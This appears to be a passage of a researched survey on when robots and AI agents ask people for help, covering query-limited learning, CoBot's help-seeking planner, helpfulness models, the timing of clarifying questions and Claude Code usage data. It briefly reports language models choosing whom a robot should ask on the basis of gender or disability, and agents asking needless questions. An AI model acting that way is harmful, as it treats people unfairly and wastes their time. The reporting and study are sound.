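- The mentor always responds and follows a fixed policy. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent can only be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor does.
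- The agent never observes the probabilities. It may see that no catastrophe occurred, but not how likely one was.
- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the two situations are a distance *d* apart, borrowing the mentor's action reduces the chance of safety by at most *L* × *d*, for some constant *L*.

They prove in their first theorem that if the number of questions grows more slowly than *T*, the regret approaches 1 in the worst case. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

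The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and sets the safe action in each one independently, so asking about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and *L* is 1. An agent that asks a few hundred questions has to guess in nearly all the sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes nearly half a million of them, so its chance of getting through all the rounds is below 1 in 100,000.

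The second result is positive, but it also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues define "simple enough" with two standard measures of how many arbitrary patterns a class can fit, the Littlestone dimension and the VC dimension. The result for the VC dimension also requires that situations not be too concentrated in any small region. A mentor who brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance would be simple enough by the VC dimension. The mentor in the negative theorem is not, because the right action there can change arbitrarily from one section to the next.

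Under these conditions, an agent can succeed with an algorithm that has two parts:

1. It keeps a weight on each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. This limits how many mistakes it makes.
2. Before taking an action, it looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If there is none close enough, it asks. This limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

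If *n* numbers describe each situation, then for a choice between two actions the bounds grow as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

Both the regret and the share of rounds with a question approach zero, but perhaps very slowly. When one number describes a situation, the bound on the share of rounds with a question halves each time *T* grows by a factor of 64. With ten numbers, *T* has to grow by a factor of about four trillion to halve the bound. These are upper bounds, so an agent might need fewer questions, but they don't guarantee that a robot with a camera would stop needing its mentor within a working lifetime.

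The theorems also concern a designated supervisor rather than a passer-by. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better not to build the application. They count the questions an agent asks but don't weigh the burden of each one. That seems right when mistakes are irreparable, since few interruptions would be disruptive enough to justify the risk of not asking.

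### Learning when to hand over control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests how well existing methods decide when to turn to an expert. At every step of its benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), the agent chooses whether to act itself or let an expert act in its place. The agent practises alone on familiar tasks, and first meets the expert and unfamiliar tasks during the test. The experts are programs rather than people.

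Each step the expert controls reduces the reward by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. At α = 1, an agent that hands over the whole task receives a reward of about zero. Since users will disagree about how large this penalty should be, the benchmark scores every method at several values of α and combines the results.

In YRC-Bench, Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm, and trained more than 2,600 decision rules. No method came first in more than three environments. One of the more successful methods asked for help at random, with a probability chosen beforehand in simulated trials. But Liu and colleagues found that their robot lost most of its gain when it asked at random moments. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues had trained their robot's warning signal on an expert's movements,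 whereas the agents in YRC-Bench had no contact with the expert before the test.

The best methods often fell well short of what was possible. To find out why, Danesh and colleagues replaced parts of them with versions that had access to the test conditions. Improving how the methods chose among candidate rules made little difference in most environments, but improving the candidates themselves brought large gains in 10 of the 19. Most of the methods ask for help whenever a single score crosses a threshold, and this rule is apparently too simple for many of these tasks.

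In 10 of the 19 environments, methods that used the agent's confidence in its next action clearly outperformed a trained detector of unfamiliar situations. This result is relevant to the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, which asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar. It does not contradict their theorem, which assumes that similar situations call for similar actions. A detector that works on images may judge two scenes alike when they need different actions, or trigger a request for help over a harmless change of background.

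### The cost that nobody observes

An agent can time its own delay and count its failed deliveries, but it can't directly measure the cost of a request to the person who receives it. Somebody has to supply a number for that cost, and the whole decision depends on it. In the first version of the parcel example, asking is worthwhile if the interruption costs less than 1 and not otherwise.

LookOut came with default values, and its users could change them or set the two thresholds themselves. This is reasonable for users, but a passer-by can't change the settings of a robot that asks for help. The robot's operator decides how much weight to give the passer-by's inconvenience, and gains from setting it low. Even a small error in that weight adds up when a fleet of robots makes the same request all day.

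Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey assumed that the robot knows everyone's cost before it plans. They also set the cost to zero when nobody answers, reasoning that a person who ignores a request was not bothered by it. They noted that this lets the robot take more risks in choosing whom to ask. Setting the cost to zero in this way would reverse the decision in the parcel example. If only the half who answer bear the cost of 1.5, the average interruption cost falls to 0.75 and the total to 1.25, which is less than the gain of 1.5, so the robot asks. The assumption may hold for someone in a closed office who never hears the robot, but a pedestrian who stops, listens and then refuses has spent about as much time as one who helps.

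More recent work on language-model agents estimates the cost of asking from the conversation. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) uses a language model, checked against human ratings, to judge how demanding each question is and whether it was justified. The cost includes a surcharge for avoidable questions, which is zero for a question with a value of 10 out of 10 and 0.6 for one with a value of 4. The overall score is the task reward minus λ times the total cost, where λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. The judge can identify a question that the agent could have answered by reading its own files, but it has much less evidence about whether the question interrupted the user during a difficult phone call. Someone also still has to set λ.

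Another approach is to tell the agent how busy the person is. *LHAW* (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model different descriptions of the user. When the user was described as a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, the gain per question was 0.13%, compared with 0.09% when the user was a supervisor. But the agents passed only 56% of the checkpoints in their tasks, down from 64.9%. Whether the more selective questioning justified that drop depends on how valuable the executive's time was.

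People's reactions to requests provide some evidence of the interruption cost, but they are hard to interpret. A person may refuse because the request was too much trouble, because they didn't trust the robot or because they didn't know the answer. Agreement doesn't prove that the request was little trouble, since people also help out of politeness. Researchers have collected data in several settings on how often people help, and these data can therefore be used to estimate *r* in the formula more reliably than the interruption cost.

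Designers can rely less on a guess about the cost of interrupting someone if they calculate the highest cost at which asking would still be worthwhile. That limit is 1 for the ordinary parcel and 2.5 for the medicine. If plausible estimates of the passer-by's cost run from 0.5 to 2, the robot with the medicine should ask whichever estimate is correct. For the ordinary parcel, the decision depends on which estimate is correct, and a designer who has no better evidence can have the robot wait for someone who is already going to that door.

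## Choosing whom to ask and where

When CoBot-2 finds nobody at the lift to help it, it can wait for someone to arrive or drive to an office and interrupt a person who is working. Waiting delays the errand, but an office visit takes more of the helper's time than helping at the lift would. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed people about this choice and then built a method for making it.

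### What people said about being asked

Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed 50 people, recruited through a Carnegie Mellon website that advertises research studies. In the first half, participants looked at partial maps of the building and said whom the robot should ask. The maps marked the robot, the people in nearby offices and the place where the robot needed help, either the lift or the kitchen. In the second half, participants imagined that the robot had come to them.

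Most participants wanted the robot to look for help at the lift or in the kitchen before disturbing anyone in an office (60% when it needed the lift and 80% when it needed coffee). They explained that people at the lift or in the kitchen would already be doing the same thing. If the robot had checked there first, 80% would be more willing to leave their own office. Three-quarters preferred the robot to ask whoever was closer, though some would accept it asking someone farther away if it passed that person's office first. Most would walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17.4% would come from anywhere in the building.

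Participants were less willing to help if they were in a meeting, if the robot had asked them recently or if it had asked them often that week. Needless trips also made them less willing. After walking to the lift, 69% would help again within eight hours if they had found nobody else there, but only 47% would if somebody else had turned up in the meantime.

These answers are about imagined requests, and it is easier to say in a survey that you would walk 15 metres than to do it while you are working, so the comparisons are probably more reliable than the percentages. They suggest that a badly chosen request can annoy someone now and also reduce the help the robot gets later in the week.

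### How long to wait at the lift

Following the survey, the robot always tries the lift first:

1. It drives to the lift and asks anyone there for help.
2. If nobody has agreed by a time limit, it estimates the cost of asking at each office and drives to the one with the lowest cost.
3. It asks the person there and waits for an answer. If the person agrees, they go to the lift together.
4. If the person is out, refuses or cannot complete the action, the robot removes that office from its list and chooses again from where it now is. It stops when someone has helped or no offices remain.

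Rosenthal and Veloso first tried to set the time limit by modelling people's arrivals at the lift as a random process. The chance that somebody would have come rose the longer the robot waited, so the robot never left. They then used the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis each day or buy a pair. A skier who rents until the fees add up to the purchase price, and then buys, never spends more than twice what the best choice in hindsight would have cost.

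For the robot, waiting is like renting and going to an office is like buying. If finding someone in an office takes three minutes, the robot waits by the lift for three minutes, then goes to an office. If somebody arrives in that time, waiting was the right choice. Otherwise the robot takes six minutes to find help, when leaving at once would have taken three. The rule doesn't require data on how often people use the lift, so it is useful on an unfamiliar floor. A robot with data showing that the lift is deserted during lectures could do better by leaving immediately.

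### Choosing an office

To compare offices, the robot calculates an expected cost for each one. In simplified notation:

cost = T + α × [A + w × (B + k × U + (1 − e) × (F + R)) + (1 − w) × R] + (1 − α) × R

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Cost of the robot's trip to the office |
| α | Chance that the person is there |
| A | Cost of asking, which depends on how busy the person is and how recently and how often they have helped |
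| w | Chance that the person agrees, which depends on the same three things |
| B | Cost of the helper's walk to the lift |
| k | Chance that somebody else is at the lift by then |
| U | Cost of having brought the helper for nothing |
| e | Chance that the helper completes the action successfully |
| F | Cost of a failed attempt |
| R | Cost of trying again with the remaining offices |

Unlike the 2011 planner by Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, the robot counts A whenever the person is in, whether or not they agree.

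Suppose both of the people the robot could ask are in, both know how to press a lift button, and there is a 30% chance that someone else will be at the lift when they get there. A wasted trip costs 2 and trying again costs 20. The nearer office costs 1 to reach and 1 to walk back from, but its occupant has already helped several times this week. Asking therefore costs 3, with a 40% chance of a yes. The farther office costs 3 each way, but the robot hasn't asked there lately, so asking costs 1 and the chance of a yes is 80%:

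nearer office: 1 + 3 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.3 × 2) + 0.6 × 20 = 16.6

farther office: 3 + 1 + 0.8 × (3 + 0.3 × 2) + 0.2 × 20 = 10.9

The robot drives past the nearer office. Most of the difference between the offices comes from the risk of a refusal, so the robot chooses well only if it accurately estimates who will agree.

To calculate R exactly, the robot would have to consider every order in which it might visit the other offices. That takes too long in a large building, so Rosenthal and Veloso used a fixed penalty larger than the cost of any successful request.

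The chance that help succeeds, e, is close to 1 for pressing a lift button but lower for tasks like working an unfamiliar coffee machine. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) distinguishes between how well a helper knows the scene and how well they know the robot's interface. Somebody who has worked in a building for years may still not understand the request on a robot's screen.

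### Simulation and deployment

Rosenthal and Veloso compared their method with two simpler ones in a simulation of 28 offices around a lift. They had observed that somebody used the real lift about every 5 minutes on one floor and every 10 minutes on another, so a simulated robot that only waited at the lift took 5 or 10 minutes on average to find help. A robot that went straight to the offices almost always found someone in under 3 minutes, but interrupted an office worker every time.

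The combined method took longer than going straight to the offices but less time than waiting. It halved office visits on the busier floor and cut them by 20% on the quieter one. Those reductions are about what one would expect if people arrive at random, since somebody would then appear within three minutes 45% of the time on the busier floor and 26% of the time on the quieter one.

The results with the real robot are harder to interpret. On the 66 lift errands of the two-week trial, CoBot only waited at the lift, and help came after about a minute, much faster than the observed lift traffic would suggest, because people were curious about the robot. The novelty had worn off by the time Rosenthal and Veloso tested the full method, and the robot waited 190 seconds on average before it left to find someone. They compared this favourably with the 5 to 10 minutes that waiting alone would take,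 but the 190 seconds doesn't include the trip to an office and back. They described the test as preliminary and did not report how many office workers agreed to help.

### Finding people who are out of sight

CoBot could tell which offices were occupied because the building had a sensor in each one. Few buildings have such sensors, and many potential helpers are in corridors and cafés. The robot in *Behavior-Tree-Based Person Search for Symbiotic Autonomous Mobile Robot Tasks* used its own observations to learn where to look for people. Over two working days, researchers at Leibniz University Hannover moved it around the ground floor of a university building while it recorded the people it detected. They divided the floor into one-metre squares and estimated how often people appeared in each.

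If people appear at a rate of μ, the chance of meeting someone within time *t* is:

P(someone appears) = 1 − e^(−μt)

The robot waits at a place until there is a 90% chance that somebody would have appeared by then. Where somebody appears every 30 seconds on average, it gives up after 69 seconds.

When the robot needs help, it chooses up to six places, favouring those where it has seen the most people. It can skip each place, drive through it or stop there and wait, so six places give more than 700 possible plans. It chooses the plan most likely to succeed within 200 seconds and carries it out as a behaviour tree, a branching structure of actions that specifies what to try next when one fails. For instance, when the robot was outside a little-used storeroom, it planned to wait at the nearby building entrance and then drive past the lifts to a seating area.

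The researchers tested the search in 588 runs over five working days. The results from the storeroom were:

| Method | Runs that found someone | Average time for successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planned mix of searching and waiting | 98.8% | 120.5 s |
| Searching without stopping to wait | 88.2% | 115.4 s |
| Going to the busiest place and waiting | 62.8% | 101.1 s |
| Going to a nearby busy place and waiting | 65.6% | 89.1 s |

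The times include the drive back to the storeroom. Going to a nearby busy place has the lowest average time only because the average leaves out the third of runs that failed, each of which took more than 200 seconds. If every failure is counted as 200 seconds, that method averages 127 seconds and the planned mix averages 121. Outside the cafeteria, where many people passed, the planned mix usually began with waiting at the door. It took 35.5 seconds, while a robot that searched without stopping took 63.0.

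In these runs, the robot counted a person as found once it had detected them within two metres for three seconds, and it did not ask anyone for help. Some of these people would have refused to help, and others would not have walked back with it. The method reduces the second problem by considering only places within a set distance of where the robot needs help.

### Learning who is likely to help

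People differ a great deal in how they respond to a robot's request for help. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues measured this in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (2021), using an online game partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each of 140 paid participants played an IT administrator who walked around a virtual 31-room office maintaining computers. Some tasks had tight time limits, some had looser ones and some were breaks. A mail robot regularly crossed the player's path and sometimes asked the player to lead it to a room.

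The robot made 1,260 requests. Participants led it to the right room 29.3% of the time, clicked "can't help" 21.3% of the time and ignored it 45.3% of the time. In the remaining cases they led it to the wrong place or accepted by mistake.

Nanavati and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which turns a score *f* into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

f = h − 0.05 − 5.90 × b − 8.60 × b × ρ

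The person's own helpfulness is *h*, which is zero for an average person. Busyness, *b*, is the shortest time in which the person could reach their next task divided by the time they have. It was 0 during breaks, 1/7 when there was just enough time to help as well, and 1/3 when there was barely enough time for the task itself. The last quantity, ρ, is the share of the robot's last five encounters with that person at which it asked for help. For a person of average helpfulness, the formula gives these chances of help:

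| | Robot asks at one encounter in five | Robot asks at every encounter |
|---|---|---|
| On a break | 49% | 49% |
| Moderately busy | 24% | 11% |
| Very busy | 7% | 1% |

Frequent requests make people less likely to help when they are busy, but make no difference during a break. Differences between people are just as large. Someone one standard deviation more helpful than average has a 92% chance of helping during a break, compared with 8% for someone one standard deviation less helpful. Even when very busy, the more helpful person has a 46% chance of helping a robot that rarely asks, about the same as an average person on a break.

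A robot can't observe *h*, so the planner starts with a range of possible values and updates it after each response. Suppose a person is equally likely to be the helpful or the unhelpful type just described. If they refuse during a break, the probability that they are the helpful type falls from 50% to 8%. If they refuse when very busy, it falls only to 35%, because the helpful type would often refuse then too. The actual planner changes its estimates more slowly, because the model mispredicted 22% of participants' responses in tests. The planner may also ask someone partly to find out how helpful they are.

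In a second study, 100 new participants each dealt with two robots in turn. One used the full model, and the other used a version without either the personal or the situational factors. Each robot met the participant 20 times, earning 1 point for reaching the right room and losing 0.2 for each request:

| Model | Requests | Times helped | Times not helped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal and situational factors | 7.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.74 |
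| Situational factors only | 9.6 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 1.87 |
| Personal factors only | 10.4 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.80 |

The full model scored about 1.5 times as much as either alternative. The increase in correct rooms was not statistically significant, and about half of the gain in score came from making fewer requests, so the size of the gain depends on the penalty of 0.2. Nanavati and colleagues chose that value because it made the robots ask about a quarter to half of the time, so it doesn't measure how much a request bothers anyone. The clearest benefit for participants was that the robot made about 40% fewer requests that they declined or ignored.

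The robot's task would be harder in a real office. The game supplied the exact value of *b*, but a physical robot would have to estimate it from signs such as walking speed or a calendar, and would also have to recognise each person. The virtual office had only one person in it, so the robot never had to choose between two people standing together. Some participants said they helped when the robot's destination was on their way, which the robot could not detect. The parameters could also change in a real office, where refusing means walking past a machine in a corridor instead of ignoring a picture on a screen.

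### Leaving busy staff alone

Hospital delivery robots depend on the same staff every day to load and unload them, and to clean them after some deliveries. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated two such robots using 33,079 transport requests recorded at the University Medical Center Freiburg. A dispatching program assigned each request either to a robot or to a porter who would carry the item by hand.

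When the program tried to minimise late deliveries, it often called on people who were already busy. In the arrangements where robots relied on porters, 46% of robot trips began when no porter was free, compared with 18% when the program sent robots out equally often but at random. A robot seems most useful when many requests are waiting, but that is also when the porters who would have to load it are busy.

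Siwek and Świetlicka then allowed a robot trip only if the latest staff report showed a free worker for both loading and unloading. The robots' calls on staff fell from 6.5 to 3.6 a day, and average lateness fell from 1.08 to 0.99 minutes per request, with each urgent specimen counted four times. Most of the improvement came from sending robots out less often. The robots also saved less staff time, 6.5 minutes a day instead of 11.9, and lateness remained slightly above the 0.97 minutes that porters achieved without robots. The figures depend on assumed loading and cleaning times, but they show that requiring a free helper can mean not using the robot.

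The rule worked less well where each location had its own worker to handle robots. It blocked some useful trips there, because a robot that set out while the worker was busy could still arrive after the worker had finished.

### Whom not to approach first

In a public place, a robot usually has no record of who has helped before, so it must choose whom to ask based on what it can see. One design rule is not to approach children, elderly people or people with physical disabilities first, because a robot can't easily tell whether they are able to help. In a factory, a robot should leave alone anyone who is working or carrying a load. A person who steps out of its way probably doesn't want to be asked, while someone looking at the robot has at least noticed it.

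The robot should also address one person in a group, since otherwise each may leave the job to the others. Liu, Korbanka and colleagues (2025), in *The Bystander Effect in Human-Robot Interaction*, report that bystanders make people less likely to help a social robot. If one member of the group gave the robot its task, that person is a sensible first choice. Bajones, Weiss and Vincze (2016), in *Help, Anyone?*, studied pairs of people whose robot needed help with a malfunction. The researchers planned to have the robot ask whoever had given the last command or, failing that, whoever was closest, because these people had been more willing to help.

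The rule about children concerns their ability to help, since they are often willing. Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which children helped robots and even enjoyed it. But a willing child may still misjudge whether it is safe to hold a lift door for a heavy machine.

The rule is too broad when applied to people with disabilities. A wheelchair user may well be able to press a lift button, and a blind person who works in a building may know it better than a sighted visitor. The robot should consider what each request involves, and it can let people decide for themselves whether they can help.

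Choosing by category can also lead to discrimination. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) had two language models choose which of two people a robot should ask to do a job. The prompts described the people only by a characteristic such as gender, ethnicity or disability. GPT-3.5 favoured nondisabled people for carrying a heavy box and cooking dinner, even over people whose disability would not affect their cooking. It favoured women for laundry, cooking and taking notes, and men for carrying the box and serving coffee. Mistral 7B instead favoured people from less powerful social groups for most of the jobs.

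Both models are several years old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The prompts also forced a choice and gave the models no other details to base it on. A robot that chooses by location and availability needs no information about anyone's ethnicity or gender, so its designers can leave that information out of the prompt.

### Whether it is fair to favour willing people

A robot that learns who is helpful will tend to go back to the same people. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could place more of the burden on women, because people often expect them to be more altruistic than men. They suggest adding a penalty for repeatedly asking the same person.

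Their own model shows why such a penalty is necessary. During a break *b* is zero, so the number of past requests has no effect on the predicted chance of help. The robot could ask a helpful person at every break, and the model would still predict that they would agree. Only the fixed penalty of 0.2 discourages asking, and it is the same for the tenth request as for the first.

There is also a good argument for favouring willing people. During breaks, a robot would have to ask the more helpful person described earlier about 1.1 times on average to get help once, and the less helpful one about 13 times. Dividing the work equally between them would mean many more interruptions, nearly all for someone who doesn't want to take part. Some people also like being asked. One participant in the online game said helping the robot made a change from the other tasks.

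But another participant helped out of pity for the robot. A colleague who always agrees loses working time, while one who ignores the robot gets the same benefit from its deliveries and loses almost no time. Rosenthal and Veloso's formula partly corrects this by adding a higher penalty for asking people who have helped recently or often. The formula is mainly meant to keep people willing to help, however, so a designer could set the penalty low for someone who never complains. To protect that person, the penalty has to rise with each request even if they keep agreeing, or the robot needs a weekly limit for each helper. A limit would make little difference in a busy lift hall, but it could leave a robot stranded on a floor with only three occupied offices.

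A robot can also let helpers choose themselves. In *Peek into the ‘White-Box’*, a robot on city streets had a peephole through which passers-by could read what it was unsure about. People helped it 29 times, and in 27 of those cases they had read the information in the peephole first. The robot did not single anyone out, so people who weren't interested could walk on. This approach relies on curiosity, though, which seems to fade, since CoBot waited longer at the lift after its first weeks.

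## When to ask during a long task

Suppose a user asks an agent for a quarterly sales report but doesn't say whether the quarters follow the calendar or the company's financial year. If the agent asks immediately, the question may be unnecessary, because the first file it opens could contain the answer. If it guesses, it may spend thirty steps building tables for the wrong dates. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, by researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers, uses a similar example and measures how fast a user's answer loses its value as the work goes on.

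### Supplying a missing detail at different points

The researchers tested agents on 84 incomplete versions of tasks, in more than 6,000 runs. They supplied the missing detail themselves at a set point, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format," instead of letting the agents ask questions. This let them measure the value of an answer separately from the agent's skill in noticing that it needs one.

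The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short jobs with software tools (6–20 actions), TheAgentCompany has office work in a simulated firm (6–49 actions), and SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real software (1–121 actions). The missing detail could be the goal (what the user wants produced), an input (where the data is), a constraint (a rule the result must satisfy) or context.

For each task, the researchers calculated the average number of actions a model took with complete instructions. They then sent the message after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of that number. For comparison, they ran each task with complete instructions and without ever supplying the detail.

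### Why an answer loses value

The researchers expected answers to lose value as the agent commits itself to a guess. If C(t) is the share of the work that depends on the missing detail and that the agent has already done by time *t*, then:

value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Suppose that knowing the file format from the start would raise the chance of success by 0.40. If the agent has already done 30% of the work that depends on the format, the answer can now add at most 0.28. Reading the source data doesn't reduce the answer's value, because the agent has to read it whatever the format. (The paper defines C as a share of the actions taken so far. On that definition, one mistaken first step would make the answer worthless, so a share of the whole task makes more sense.)

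The bound assumes that the agent cannot undo its actions. An agent can't unsend an email, but it can often convert a table that it saved in the wrong format. The bound also doesn't specify how fast C grows. The researchers argued that C grows fastest for goals, which shape every later step, and more slowly for inputs, which affect only the steps that use them. They did not measure C directly.

### What the answers were worth

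The results below are pass@3 scores, the share of tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Benchmark and missing detail | Never supplied | Complete instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
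| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as giving complete instructions. Most of the benefit was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. In one task, the user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", and without clarification the agents produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When the message asking for CSV came at 10%, they produced CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

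The researchers conclude that supplying a missing input helps until about halfway through a task. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and look, so it depends less on being told. The evidence for the halfway mark is weak on MCP-Atlas, where the score was 0.36 when the detail came 30% or 50% of the way through and 0.33 when it never came, a difference of about one in 28 combinations of task and model. The evidence from software repairs is stronger, with a score of 0.79 when the detail came at the halfway point and 0.63 when it never came.

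TheAgentCompany adds little evidence about timing, because the agents solved at most 29% of its tasks even with complete instructions. Models tended to succeed on the same tasks, which the researchers took as a sign that the timing pattern comes from the tasks and not from the models. But models would also succeed on the same tasks if they found the same ones hard, and timing made almost no difference on this benchmark.

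### Whether a late answer does harm

The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that clarification of any type after the middle of a task leaves the agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agent scored 0.68 when it received constraints 90% of the way through the task, against 0.56 without them, and late goals and inputs also helped. On MCP-Atlas, a late goal made no real difference. Late inputs there led to lower scores than never asking, but the gap at 90% (0.25 against 0.33) amounts to two or three combinations out of 28. Context supplied at 70% also led to a lower score (0.40 against 0.60), a difference of one combination out of five.

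A late answer can sometimes do harm. In one task on TheAgentCompany, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands. They rescaled what they had already written, which sometimes introduced rounding errors. Late answers may do less harm in software tasks because an agent can rewrite a function and run the tests again.

The SWE-Bench Pro figures probably make late answers look somewhat better than they are. With complete instructions, some of those repairs took a single action, so the "90%" message arrived at the first action, just as the "10%" message did. The researchers also suspect that a separate message draws more attention to a detail than the same words inside a long set of instructions, which may be why some scores are higher than those with complete instructions.

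Late answers also waste work. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of earlier actions that an agent with complete instructions would not have taken rose from 0.7 when the missing information came 10% of the way through the task to 10.4 when it came at 90%. These figures overstate the waste, because the agent learned something about the task from some of those actions. An agent that realises late in a repair that it has been guessing at a rule should still usually ask, and expect to redo part of the work.

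### When models chose to ask

The researchers also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which agents could ask a simulated user questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. The models chose when to ask, but their instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-asker. That seems harsh because every task was missing a detail, although an agent could complete some tasks without it. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude asked at 50%, which the researchers consider too late for questions about goals. They base this on pooled results from all three benchmarks, but on TheAgentCompany alone, supplying the goal early made no reliable difference.

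Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, even though GPT-5.2 asked earlier and more often. Claude may have asked better questions, which benchmarks such as HiL-Bench are designed to score, or it may have been better at the tasks. Newer models have since replaced all three. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The percentages therefore apply to models from late 2025, and newer ones may ask at quite different rates.

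### Interrupting people at a good moment

The moment when asking would most help the task may be a bad time to interrupt the person. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites two studies of interruption. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed that the effects of an interruption depend on when in a task it comes. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) measured the harm done by badly timed interruptions in *The Cost of Interrupted Work: More Speed and Stress*. As the title suggests, someone who hurries to make up for an interruption may finish on time but under more stress, which an agent would miss if it checked only whether its user met a deadline.

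These results favour asking when the person is between tasks. Someone who has just sent an email has little to keep in mind, but someone interrupted halfway through a calculation may have to start again. An office robot could wait until the person at the nearest desk puts down the phone. A software agent usually has less information about what its user is doing, but it can detect when the user last typed something.

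For questions about the goal, the two considerations often both favor asking early. In the first minute after handing over a job, the user is probably still at the keyboard and thinking about it. Forty minutes later, the user is doing something else and has to recall what the job was. An agent can therefore read the instructions, skim the relevant files and ask about anything unclear in the goal before the user leaves.

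### Combining questions and working while waiting

Batching means saving up several questions and asking them together. Suppose the user loses three minutes to each interruption, however short the question, and spends one more minute on each answer. Four questions asked separately would then take 16 minutes of the user's time, while all four in a single message would take 7.

When an agent saves up questions to ask together, the first has to wait until the last is ready. If the first is about the goal, the agent may spend that time building the wrong thing. One answer can also make other questions unnecessary. For example, if the user only wants a spreadsheet, the agent doesn't need to ask about chart colours. It makes sense to ask about the goal straight away, along with anything else the agent already knows it will need, and to save smaller questions for the next natural stopping point.

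An agent doesn't have to stop while it waits for an answer. In the sales report example, it can collect the monthly figures, which it needs under either definition, and put off adding them up into quarters. C in the bound then stays at zero, so the answer keeps its full value. If the user typically takes twenty minutes to reply and the agent will need the answer in fifteen, it should ask now instead of waiting until it is stuck.

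This works only if the agent can tell which steps depend on the answer. If it finishes the other steps before the user replies, it can sometimes carry on with the likelier option, provided it can still switch to the other one and tells the user what it assumed. It should not delete files or pay a bill based on such an assumption.

### How often coding agents stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best usage data on these questions. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

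Anthropic examined 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by users. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
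| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrected a mistake. Some of these were everyday versions of the late messages in the timing study, where a user notices a wrong guess and supplies a fact the agent could have asked for. Others must have concerned mistakes that no question would have prevented, and the figures don't separate the two.

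On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, its questions also increased faster than users' interruptions did. This is encouraging, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Claude also classified the reasons in the table, and Anthropic could check those classifications only against internal data.

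### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve every action. Most of these approval prompts are requests for permission rather than help, and they protect the user only if the user reads them.

People are unlikely to read approval requests carefully when an agent sends them often. In a sample of nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Someone who had to approve every action would see about 124 reversible ones for each irreversible one. After a hundred harmless requests in a row, a person can easily approve the next one without reading it, which is called approval fatigue. An unread approval is in one respect worse than no prompt, because the record shows that a person agreed to the action.

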